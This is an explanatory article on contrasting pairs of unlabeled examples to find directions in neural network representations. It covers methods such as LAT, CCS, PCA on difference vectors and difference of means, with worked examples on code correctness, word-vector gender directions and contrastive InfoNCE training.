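# Contrastive pairs of unlabeled examples for finding distinctions in neural network representations

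## What does it mean to contrast two unlabeled examples?

Contrasting unlabeled examples is a method for finding out which properties of its input a neural network represents. A researcher gives the network two inputs that differ in some property, such as a true and a false statement, without marking which is which, and compares the numbers the network computes for each. A single comparison establishes little, because any two inputs differ in many ways. But over dozens of pairs, the differences may share a common direction, which researchers can then use to sort unlabeled inputs. Researchers have used this method to look for representations of truth, emotion and risk in language models and, more recently, of the correctness of computer programs.

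*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, 2025) shows two solutions to a task from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list of whole numbers. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 3, 4, 5, 7 the answer is 3 + 5 = 8. A language model wrote the first solution, which adds up the odd numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and returns 7 for this list. The second is the benchmark's reference solution, which counts as correct and returns 8.

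The wrong program looks correct at a glance. CodeLlama 7B, a language model specialized in code, even gives it a higher probability than the right one, so ranking the two by probability would select the program with the bug. Asking the model to state its confidence in each program did not put the right one first either. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues therefore turned to the model's intermediate computations to see if these separate the two programs.

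### From two programs to a direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, usually several thousand numbers long. This vector is called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. A prompt of 100 tokens in a network with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states, so researchers have to choose which ones to compare.

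Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues use the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer. Their models process text from left to right, and a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole program. The experimenter runs the model on the task with the wrong program, then separately on the task with the right program, and keeps the two last-token vectors from each layer. The model generates no text at this stage. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, a follow-up by Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), compares this choice with the common alternative of averaging over all the program's tokens.

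Subtracting one vector from the other, number by number, gives a difference vector. Both prompts contain the same task description, and the hope is that subtraction removes most of what they share. Any difference between the programs can remain, not only the bug. In the follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues list the incidental differences in this pair. The wrong program uses a loop with a running total, while the right one uses a comprehension (Python's compact way of building a list). The variable names also differ. One program tests for oddness by checking that the remainder after division by two is not 0, and the other checks that it is 1. With only this pair, nobody could tell whether a difference in the vectors comes from correctness or style.

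That is why the method needs many contrast pairs, meaning pairs of inputs that are alike in most respects and differ in the property under study. What it looks for across them is a direction: a vector $v$ in the space of hidden states that serves as an axis. Projecting a hidden state $h$ on $v$ means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products, then dividing by the length of $v$:

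$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is a single number, called the score. If a direction tracks correctness, a correct program should score higher on it than an incorrect program for the same task, even on tasks that were not used to find the direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one way to obtain such a direction. Each difference vector is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, so twenty pairs give twenty points. PCA shifts the points so that their average is zero, then finds the line along which they spread out most, called the first principal component. PCA doesn't take into account what the spread represents, so if the programs in the pairs differ most in length or formatting, the line will follow that difference.

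PCA also doesn't determine which end of the line corresponds to "correct". At each layer, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues check how the correct programs in their pairs score, and flip the direction if most of them score low. Each layer yields its own direction, so they choose the layer whose direction best separates the programs in a further set of validation pairs.

Two other ways to find a direction start from labeled examples. The difference of means is the average hidden state of the correct programs minus the average hidden state of the incorrect ones. It points from incorrect to correct, so its sign doesn't have to be determined separately. A probe is a small classifier fitted to the hidden states while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and usually converts the sum into a probability, so its weights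 also form a direction. A probe ordinarily learns from labels, such as whether each program passed its tests.

### Senses of "unlabeled"

Researchers use the word "unlabeled" to describe the prompt, the fit, or the whole procedure.

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues pair one correct and one incorrect program "without explicit labels in the stimuli", meaning that the prompts they use to fit the direction contain a task and some code but don't mention correctness. A prompt that names the property is also label-free if both members of the pair get the same wording. For example, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ask the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a statement, whether the statement is true or false. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues switch to this kind of wording when they score new programs.

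In the 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues also try a prompt that contains the label. It opens with an instruction to write a correct implementation when the right program follows, and an incorrect implementation when the wrong one does. They use this prompt only to fit the direction, because at test time the instruction would reveal the answer. Even during fitting, it changes what the contrast contains, since the hidden states may differ because of the instruction, whether or not the model detects the bug.

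In a stricter sense, "unlabeled" means that the procedure that computes the direction does not use information about which member of a pair has the property. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) takes a yes-no question, such as whether 22 + 59 is 237, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two versions must be true, but nobody has to know which to write them. The paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), then fits a linear probe that gives the two versions opposite and confident scores.

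Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), developed by Zou and colleagues and adapted to code by Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, applies PCA to difference vectors. In the original version, the pairs can even be random, so some may consist of two true statements or two false ones. Zou and colleagues report that the natural variation within random pairs is often enough. In their view, doing without annotators saves labor and also avoids annotators' bias, which matters when reading a model's representations for information that people lack.

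In its strictest sense, "unsupervised" means that no labels are used at any step, including choosing the sign and the layer. "Label-free fitting" will have this meaning here. LAT does not meet this standard, although Zou and colleagues call it unsupervised. They acknowledge that they use labels to identify the direction's sign and the best layer, though not to extract the direction itself. In one of their experiments on TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that invite common misconceptions, they used 25 labeled questions from another dataset for this purpose.

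CCS comes closer to working without labels. Burns and colleagues read the last layer by default, and where a network has both an encoder and a decoder, they use the one on which the probe generally reaches the lower loss, which can be measured without answers. Deciding whether a high score means true or false is harder, because the loss is the same either way. In their evaluations they compute the accuracy both ways and report the better figure, which requires the answers to the test questions. An appendix describes a way to decide without them. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and the group in which the probe places it is the false one. The argument is sound as long as the model can handle conjunctions, but Burns and colleagues offer it as possible in principle and do not rely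 on it for their results. They also balanced their datasets so that both answers were equally common, which requires knowing the answers.

These late uses of labels can greatly affect the results. The sign is a single yes-or-no choice, but a direction that sorts 80 percent of pairs correctly sorts only 20 percent correctly if its sign is reversed. Reporting the better of the two figures also means that no method can score below 50 percent. The choice of layer can matter nearly as much. For OpenCoder, one of the four models that Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues study, the layer chosen on validation pairs identified the right HumanEval program out of four in 44.0 percent of tasks, compared with 56.5 percent for the best layer in hindsight.

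Part of that gap may be luck, since each choice of layer on HumanEval uses only fifteen validation pairs. A worthless direction has about a 6 percent chance of ranking 11 or more of the fifteen pairs correctly, so in a 32-layer network we should expect about two worthless layers to look good. Testing on other tasks keeps this luck out of the reported accuracy, but choosing the layer still requires labels.

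The table sets out where labels enter each method. LAT has two rows, because the application to programs departs from the original.

| Method | Building the pairs | Ordering the pairs | Fitting | Choosing the sign | Choosing the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | No: each question gets both answers | No: "Yes" comes first, true or not | No | Yes in the evaluations; avoidable in principle | No: last layer by default |
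| LAT for a concept such as truth (Zou and colleagues) | No: random pairs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| LAT for programs (Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues) | Yes: test results | Known: correct and incorrect hidden states sit in separate sets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Difference of means | Yes: labels sort the examples into two groups | Yes | Yes | Follows from the fit | Yes, on labeled validation pairs (follow-up by Ribeiro and colleagues) |
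| Supervised linear probe | Needs no pairs | Does not arise | Yes | Follows from the fit | Often, on labeled held-out data; last layer in Burns and colleagues |

### Why a pair of programs already carries a label

The programs differ from the yes-no questions in the first column. Anyone can write "Yes" and "No" after a question without knowing the answer, but pairing a correct program with an incorrect one requires first finding out which programs are incorrect. For HumanEval, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues had three small models write ten attempts each at every task, ran the attempts against the benchmark's tests, and took the incorrect programs from those that failed. The correct program was the reference solution. Each pair therefore depends on a test result and an assumption that the reference solution is correct, even if the prompt doesn't label either program as correct or incorrect.

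Programs offer no obvious way to avoid this, because they have no equivalent of negating an answer. Changing "Yes" to "No" flips whether an answer is true, but changing a line in a broken program usually leaves it broken. One could pair two generated attempts at random, as LAT permits, but in many pairs both attempts would be correct or both would be incorrect. If a model solves a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, two independent attempts differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half and only 18 percent when $p$ is 0.1.

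Whether the labels are a drawback depends on what the direction is for. Burns and colleagues are interested in questions that people cannot answer reliably, so a method that needs the answers is of little use to them. Labels are less of a drawback for code. In each round of the HumanEval experiment, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues fit the direction on 15 tasks, choose the layer on another 15 and test on the remaining 121. They therefore need test results for 30 tasks to rank programs for the others without running them. A developer who has good tests for only some tasks could use this method if the direction found on those tasks still tracks correctness on the rest.

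## Why does subtracting one example from the other expose a distinction?

Much of what a hidden state contains has nothing to do with whether a program is correct. The task, the programming language and the wording of the prompt all affect the numbers, and from one task to the next their effect can be far larger than that of a bug. To see how subtraction removes what the two members of a pair share, suppose that each hidden state in pair $i$ is a sum of three vectors:

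$$h_i^{+} = c_i + a^{+} + e_i^{+}, \qquad h_i^{-} = c_i + a^{-} + e_i^{-}$$

The vector $c_i$ stands for the content that both members share, such as the task description. The network adds $a^{+}$ if the input has the property and $a^{-}$ if it doesn't. Everything else goes into $e_i^{+}$ and $e_i^{-}$, for instance the effect of writing a loop instead of a comprehension. The difference vector is then

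$$d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} = g + r_i, \qquad \text{with } g = a^{+} - a^{-} \text{ and } r_i = e_i^{+} - e_i^{-}$$

Subtraction removes the shared content $c_i$, however large it is. It leaves a vector $g$, which is the same in every pair, and a remainder $r_i$, which varies from pair to pair. If the remainders point in many different directions, $g$ is all that the difference vectors have in common.

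### The assumption behind the cancellation

The cancellation assumes very little, because any two vectors equal their midpoint plus and minus half their difference, and a researcher can always treat the midpoint as the shared content. The stronger assumption is that the property adds roughly the same vector whatever the content, which is why $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ carry no index $i$. For programs, a wrong stopping condition in a sorting function must shift the last token's hidden state in roughly the same direction as a wrong test for odd numbers.

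The idea that a network might work this way predates today's language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the well-known observation that in word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Gender seems to add about the same vector to a royal title as to an ordinary noun.

Later papers define this assumption in stronger and weaker forms. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) calls a network additively linear if all pairs that differ only in a given concept have the same difference vector. Its weaker condition, directional linearity, requires only that the differences be multiples of one vector, so a concept may shift some inputs further than others. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), the multiple must also be positive. Without that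 requirement, correctness could move some programs forward along the direction and others backward, and a high score would not indicate a correct program.

Whether any of these conditions holds depends on the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The survey argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only when all four are specified. For example, "CodeLlama represents correctness as a direction" is incomplete without the layer and token, the tests that define correctness, and the programs in the dataset.

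One way to check the assumption is to measure how closely the difference vectors align. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between each difference vector and a common vector that summarizes them. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways.

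The method can work even when agreement is low. Suppose that $g$ has length 2 and the remainder spreads evenly over 1,000 other directions, with a variance of 0.1 in each. The remainder is then about 10 long, so the cosine similarity between a typical difference vector and $g$ is only about 0.2. But averaging over 400 pairs shrinks the remainder to a length of about 0.5 and leaves $g$ unchanged. Projecting a new pair's difference vector onto $g$ also works well, since hardly any of the remainder lies along that direction.

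Real remainders are probably less evenly spread. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests agreement in experiments on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output. The more the difference vectors agreed, the better the steering worked and the better the direction separated examples with the property from examples without it. But depending on the type of prompt, steering moved 29 to 43 percent of examples in the opposite direction to the one intended, and about half on the six datasets where it worked worst. This is indirect evidence about reading a property, since a direction can separate examples well and still steer the output poorly. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that behavioral properties in general add the same vector to every input.

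Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Representation Engineering Works*, offer a more ambitious explanation based on attention, the operation through which a token's hidden state takes in information from other tokens. They start from the fact that each token's attention weights add up to 1, and derive that one component dominates the output of every layer. In Idefics2-8B, a model that processes images and text, the cosine similarity between this component and the attention output was above 0.98 in all layers. They argue that the dominant component hardly distinguishes one concept from another, and that subtraction removes it, leaving smaller, more informative components.

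The derivation has two gaps. It writes the matrix of attention weights as a sum over perpendicular components, which works for symmetric matrices, but attention matrices are generally not symmetric. Its components are also indexed by token position, whereas the direction of a concept lies in the space of hidden states. The simpler argument doesn't depend on this derivation, because whatever the two inputs share cancels, whether or not it dominates.

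### Why the order of the pairs matters

Even if $g$ is common to all the difference vectors, PCA may not find it easily, because the result depends on which member of each pair the researcher subtracts from the other.

The reason is centring, the step in which PCA shifts the average of the points to zero. The statistics paper *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that without centring, the first principal component mostly reflects the average level of the data instead of the variation around it. The average is unimportant in most applications, but if the correct program always comes first, the average of the difference vectors is close to $g$, so centring removes what the researcher is looking for.

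A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that correctness separates the two programs in each pair by 2 along the first axis, and that a difference in style separates them by 1 along the second axis, sometimes one way and sometimes the other. With the correct program always first, four pairs might give the difference vectors

$$(2, 1), \quad (2, -1), \quad (2, 1), \quad (2, -1)$$

The mean of the differences is (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so all the remaining variation lies along the second axis. PCA therefore returns the style direction, even though correctness makes twice as large a difference in every pair.

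Now reverse the last two pairs, so that the incorrect program comes first in them. Their difference vectors change sign, and the four become

$$(2, 1), \quad (2, -1), \quad (-2, -1), \quad (-2, 1)$$

The mean is now (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so PCA returns the direction of correctness. The hidden states are the same as before, and only the order of subtraction has changed.

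Reversing pairs lets PCA find correctness only if correctness is the largest difference between the programs. If style separates the programs by 3 instead of 1, the vectors are (2, 3), (2, −3), (−2, −3) and (−2, 3). The variance is 4 along the first axis and 9 along the second, so PCA returns style again.

The general formula takes three steps. Let the property separate the members of every pair by a gap $D$, and let the member with the property come first in a share $p$ of the pairs. Along the direction of the property, a difference vector then has the value $+D$ with probability $p$ and $-D$ with probability $1-p$. Its mean is $pD - (1-p)D = (2p-1)D$. Its square is always $D^2$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

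$$D^2 - (2p-1)^2 D^2 = 4p(1-p)\,D^2$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $D^2$, and it falls to zero at $p = 1$ and at $p = 0$. The amount $D^2$ doesn't disappear as the order becomes more regular. It moves from the variance into the mean:

| Share of pairs with the property first ($p$) | Squared mean, as a share of $D^2$ | Variance, as a share of $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
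| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The order therefore doesn't need to be exactly balanced. In the first version of the example, with a style variance of 1, PCA would return correctness as long as $p$ is between about 0.07 and 0.93 and style varies independently of the order. If style separates the programs by 3, PCA won't return correctness for any value of $p$.

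The same calculation holds in any number of dimensions. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) gives the matrix version, in which centring subtracts a matrix built from the mean alone from the data's second-moment matrix (the matrix of average products between coordinates, up to a scale factor). If the mean lies exactly along the first component of the uncentred data, centred PCA skips that component and starts with the second. When the difference vectors are all taken in a fixed order, the skipped component can be the one that represents the property under study.

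### How existing methods arrange their pairs

The formula offers a reason for a step in LAT that can look arbitrary. When Zou and colleagues study what they call functions, such as honesty, they run the same text under two instructions, one of which asks for the function, so they know the order of each pair. But before applying PCA, they multiply the difference vectors by $+1$ and $-1$ in alternation, which sets $p$ to one half. Choosing each sign by coin flip would usually work too, but less reliably for small sets. Zou and colleagues consider as few as five pairs sufficient for some tasks, and five coin flips have a 1 in 16 chance of leaving all the pairs the same way round, which would remove the gap.

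For concepts such as truth, Zou and colleagues pair stimuli at random. A true statement is then as likely to come first as second, so the average difference is zero apart from chance. But if half of the statements are true, half of the random pairs will contain two true or two false statements. The variance along the direction of truth will then be half of what it would be if each pair matched a true statement with a false one, in mixed order.

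Random pairs also have little shared content to cancel. The difference between two independent draws varies in the same directions as a single draw, with twice the variance. PCA on many random pairs should therefore find about the same direction as PCA on the individual hidden states, apart from the effect of LAT's rescaling of the difference vectors. If LAT succeeds with random pairs, it is because truth already dominates the variation among the prompts. Zou and colleagues found that pairing can give better results when the paired examples are similar in everything but the target.

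*EasySteer* (2025), a paper describing a software framework for steering, includes a variant in which the order of each pair doesn't matter. Its "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members and applies PCA to all the resulting vectors. Each pair then contributes half its difference vector and the negative of that half, which is equivalent to entering the pair in both orders. The mean of these vectors is exactly zero, so subtracting it removes none of the variance due to the property.

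The two versions of each question differ in their last word as well as in truth, and Burns and colleagues use a fixed order to remove the average effect of that word. They subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" version, which is the same as centring the difference vectors. "Yes" always comes first, so $p$ is 1 for the choice of word and centring removes its average effect. The true version comes first only when the answer is "Yes", which is half the time in their balanced datasets, so truth keeps all its variance.

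If the answers were unbalanced, this procedure would also remove part of the truth direction. With only one "Yes" in ten answers, 36 percent of its variance would remain. Researchers have since examined this weakness with unbalanced training sets.

In principle, the same trick could work for programs. In the earlier example, style separates the programs by 3. If that difference is in length, a researcher who puts the longer program first in every pair gets (2, 3), (−2, 3), (2, 3) and (−2, 3). The mean is (0, 3), so centring removes the effect of length and PCA returns the direction of correctness. This requires no test results, but it fails if correct programs are usually longer, because $p$ for correctness then also moves away from one half. Centring also doesn't remove variation in how much longer the first program is.

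### What a difference of means recovers

When the order is known, a researcher can average the difference vectors instead of using PCA. In the original example, the average is (2, 0), which is the direction of correctness with the right length and sign. It stays (2, 0) if the style difference grows from 1 to 3, because the style differences point in opposite directions and cancel.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that when the pairs have equal weight, the average of their differences equals the difference between the two groups' means. Shuffling the incorrect programs among the tasks would therefore change the individual difference vectors but not their average. Good pairs still help because they ensure that both groups contain the same tasks, which makes their content the same on average.

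Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, use the extreme case to compare the two approaches. If every difference vector is the same, the mean of the differences recovers it exactly, while the first principal component doesn't exist, because there is no variance. They also prove that for any set of pairs, the mean of the differences is the vector $v$ that minimizes the average squared distance

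$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v \rVert^2$$

This follows because the mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. The mean difference is therefore the best single vector for moving examples without the property to their partners, but not necessarily the best direction for telling the two groups apart, since the objective doesn't account for how much each group varies along $v$.

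Im and Li then steered Llama-7B-Chat toward seven behaviors, including refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean of the differences gave 62 to 90 percent accuracy, depending on the behavior, while PCA on the differences gave 32 to 68 percent. The mean did better on all seven behaviors. In a plot for corrigibility, examples with and without the behavior differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the one PCA found.

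The accuracy figures probably make PCA look worse than it is. Im and Li scale the principal component to a length of 1 and multiply it by at most 3, but leave the mean at its original length, which may be much greater. Two versions of PCA, one on differences and one on single hidden states, also gave the correct answer probabilities within half a percentage point of each other for every behavior, which would make sense if neither vector had much effect on the model.

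The plot is stronger evidence, because the length of a vector doesn't affect its direction. But Im and Li write the method with the positive example always first and leave out LAT's alternating signs. With centring, this is the case $p = 1$, where the formula predicts failure. Their result is a reason to avoid PCA on pairs in a fixed order, but it gives little evidence about LAT as Zou and colleagues describe it.

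*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), however, reports that PCA on positive-minus-negative differences was the strongest steering method in its main comparison. Removing the PCA direction from one set of mean vectors lowered their steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

PCA can succeed with a fixed order in at least two ways. If the software skips centring, the average square in the first example is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so PCA picks the first axis, correctness. Directional linearity also allows the property to have a stronger effect in some pairs than in others. If correctness separates half of the pairs by 1 and the other half by 3, the mean gap is still 2, but a variance of 1 remains after centring. PCA would then find correctness because its effect is uneven.

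A difference of means is the simpler choice for pairs of programs whose test results are known, but it can't be computed when nobody knows which member of each pair has the property. If the order within pairs is mixed, the average difference is $(2p-1)g$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$, where PCA works best.

### Variance as confidence and consistency

PCA on difference vectors and CCS look like unrelated methods, since PCA maximizes variance and CCS looks for confident, opposite scores. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, showed that the variance contains both of these ideas. Let $X$ be the score of the first member of a pair along some direction, and $Y$ the score of the second. Then

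$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\,2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]}_{\text{consistency}} \; - \; \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y])^2}_{\text{normalization}}$$

The confidence term is large when scores are far from zero. The consistency term is large when the two members of a pair get scores of opposite sign, as a statement and its negation should. The normalization term is zero when both sets of scores have the same average, which Burns and colleagues ensure by centring.

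Suppose all scores are either $+1$ or $-1$, so that confidence is always 2. If the members of a pair always have opposite scores, with the $+1$ first in half of the pairs, the consistency term adds 2 and the variance is 4. If they always have the same score, as they would for the topic of a question, the consistency term is −2 and the variance is 0, so the shared content cancels. If the scores are unrelated, the consistency term is 0 and the variance is 2. If the first member always scores $+1$ and the second always $-1$, confidence and consistency add up to 4, but the normalization term subtracts 4 and the variance is 0, as the formula gives for $p = 1$.

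The decomposition helps explain why Burns and colleagues got similar results from CCS and from splitting examples by the first principal component of the centred differences. Across their datasets and five of their models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy and the second method averaged 70.1 percent. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later built on the same connection with a method called VINC-S. It includes a term for negative covariance between the two members' scores, which the group interprets as encouraging consistency under negation. The group also proposes that a statement and its paraphrases should get roughly the same score, a requirement that pairs alone don't impose.

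The CCS and PCA objectives treat small gaps differently. A CCS probe can increase its weights until even a small gap produces confident answers. PCA compares directions of equal length, so a larger gap outranks a smaller one. Neither objective includes a term for truth, so any property that differs within pairs, in an order that varies from pair to pair, will satisfy both confidence and consistency.

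### Why the sign stays undetermined

PCA doesn't determine the sign of $v$. Variance depends on squares, so replacing $v$ with $-v$ reverses the sign of every score without changing the variance. *EasySteer*, like Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, therefore uses labeled examples to choose the sign.

A better algorithm could not avoid this, because the information is missing from the data. The expression $4p(1-p)$ stays the same when $p$ and $1-p$ are swapped, so it cannot indicate which member has the property. The sign is in the mean, $(2p-1)g$. A balanced order gives the property its full variance but sets the mean to zero, which removes the distinction between the property's two ends.

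Restoring the sign takes only a few labels if the direction is good. If a direction ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly, one labeled pair gives the right sign 80 percent of the time, and a majority vote among three gives it about 90 percent of the time. If the direction ranks only 60 percent correctly, even a majority vote among 25 labeled pairs gives the wrong sign about 15 percent of the time.

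In some cases neither sign is right. Suppose that correctness shifts the hidden state by $+2$ along some axis for half of the tasks and by $-2$ for the other half. If the correct program always comes first, the difference vectors are $+2$ and $-2$ in equal numbers. A property that always shifts the hidden state by $+2$ produces the same differences if half of the pairs are in reverse order. PCA returns the same axis in both cases, and a researcher without labels could not tell them apart. But in the first case, a high score does not predict correctness.

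## How has representation learning used pairs in place of labels?

PCA on difference vectors, LAT and CCS use pairs to analyze a trained network's representations. Representation learning can use pairs earlier, to train a network called an encoder, which turns inputs into vectors that make later tasks such as classification easier. Labels can also guide this training, but pairs of inputs that belong together take less work to collect because they often occur naturally, such as two crops of the same photograph or two halves of the same document.

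Training usually teaches an encoder to give the two members of a pair similar vectors, so it learns to ignore whatever differs between them. LAT and CCS instead use pairs to find that difference in a trained network's hidden states. No comparison of pairs can find a distinction that training has left out of those states.

### Differences between word vectors

Researchers used word pairs to study neural networks well before today's language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, then used the word vectors it had learned to answer questions such as "year is to years as law is to what?". They subtracted the vector for "year" from the vector for "years", added the vector for "law", and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity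 to the result. If every plural differs from its singular by the same vector, the answer is "laws".

On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, the best word vectors gave the right word 39.6 percent of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time. Accuracy was 62.2 percent for verbs but only 23.9 percent for adjectives, so the difference between the vectors of paired words is more constant for some relations than for others. The training used no pairs. The pair "year" and "years" was used only after training, as a single labeled example of the relation.

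The difference between two paired words, however, can include more than the intended distinction. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out that "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, so its difference from "woman" contains more than gender. They therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, using 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. The ten differences were not parallel, but in a PCA, one direction accounted for most of their variance.

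The female word comes first in every pair. This fixed order is harmless here because Bolukbasi and colleagues' algorithm subtracts each pair's midpoint from both words, as "Center PCA" in *EasySteer* does.

Ten vectors are a small sample for PCA, which always returns a top component, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran it on sets of ten random vectors. The variance there fell off much more gradually from one component to the next, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the dominant direction. But the comparison doesn't show that ten other pairs would give the same direction, and she–he, her–his and herself–himself are far from independent of one another. The paper also includes a plot of words spread out by gender, but it shows only selected words, so it doesn't test the direction.

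Words outside the pairs provide better evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the vectors for occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The difference therefore includes stereotypes from the training text as well as the meaning of the two pronouns.

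A direction can rank a pair correctly and still misclassify one of its members. For example, "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out. Comparing the two words tells them apart correctly, but splitting words at zero would classify both as female.

### Training an encoder to match pairs

Contrastive training teaches an encoder by comparing examples. For instance, a researcher makes two random crops of a photograph of a dog and uses one as the anchor and the other as the positive, the example that should match the anchor. Other photographs, picked at random, serve as negatives. The encoder computes a vector for each image, and training adjusts the encoder's weights to make the anchor's vector more similar to the positive's and less similar to the negatives'.

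The negatives are there to stop the encoder from giving every image the same vector. Identical vectors would make the two crops match perfectly but would be useless for anything else. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) calls this failure representation collapse.

A widely used loss for this training is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It treats the task as multiple choice: given the anchor, which candidate is the positive? In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, the loss for one anchor is

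$$-\log \frac{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} e^{s(u,v_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $u$ is the anchor's vector, $v_0$ the positive's, and $v_1$ to $v_K$ those of the negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. With a temperature of 0.5 and three negatives, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Similarity to the anchor | $e^{s/\tau}$ | Share of the total |
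|---|---|---|---|
| Second crop of the same photo | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.57 |
| Another dog | 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.21 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Lorry | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The shares are the probabilities that the encoder assigns to each answer. The loss is $-\log 0.57$, or about 0.56. An encoder that gives every image the same vector would assign each answer a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39.

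The shares also determine how hard training pushes each negative away, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is its share divided by $\tau$. Training therefore pushes the other dog away about 2.7 times as hard as it pushes the lorry. This is useful if the encoder should tell individual dogs apart, but harmful if it should group dogs together.

With enough data and a flexible enough encoder, the exponential score becomes proportional to the candidate's probability given this anchor divided by its overall probability. Van den Oord and colleagues also show that $\log N$ minus the average loss, where $N$ is the number of candidates, is a lower bound on the mutual information between anchor and positive, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the average loss in the example were 0.56, the bound would be $\log 4 - 0.56 \approx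 1.39 - 0.56 = 0.83$. With four candidates, the bound cannot exceed 1.39 even when the mutual information is larger, which is one reason to use many negatives.

Their speech experiment shows how much the choice of negatives matters. They trained a network without labels to recognize the true continuation of a recording, using 100 hours of speech from 251 people. A linear classifier trained with labels then identified speech sounds from the network's vectors with 64.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for a network trained on labels throughout. It also identified the speaker 97.4 percent of the time.

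Accuracy on speech sounds fell to 57.3 percent when the negatives came only from other recordings by a mix of speakers, compared with 64.6 percent when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because a network can reject other speakers by voice alone, so training does less to make it represent what they are saying. If the negatives differ from the anchor in some easily detected way, training may reward the encoder for representing that difference instead of the intended one.

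### When do pairs recover classes?

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) set out conditions under which learning from pairs works. They assume that the data come from classes the researcher doesn't see, such as "dog" and "lorry". A similar pair is two examples drawn independently from one randomly chosen class. A negative is a single example from a class chosen in a new random draw.

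For an anchor $x$, a positive $x^{+}$ and one negative $x^{-}$, the training loss depends on the margin

$$m = f(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x^{+}) - f(x^{-})\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the encoder. One of the losses they consider, the hinge loss, is $\max(0, 1-m)$, so a margin of 1 or more costs nothing and a margin of 0 costs 1. After training, a simple classifier averages the vectors of each class and assigns a new example to the class whose average has the larger inner product with it. Computing the averages takes labels, but possibly only a few.

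Let $q$ be the probability that two randomly picked classes are the same. With enough training pairs, the average loss of this classifier on two-class tasks satisfies

$$L_{\text{classifier}} \le \frac{L_{\text{pairs}} - q}{1-q}$$

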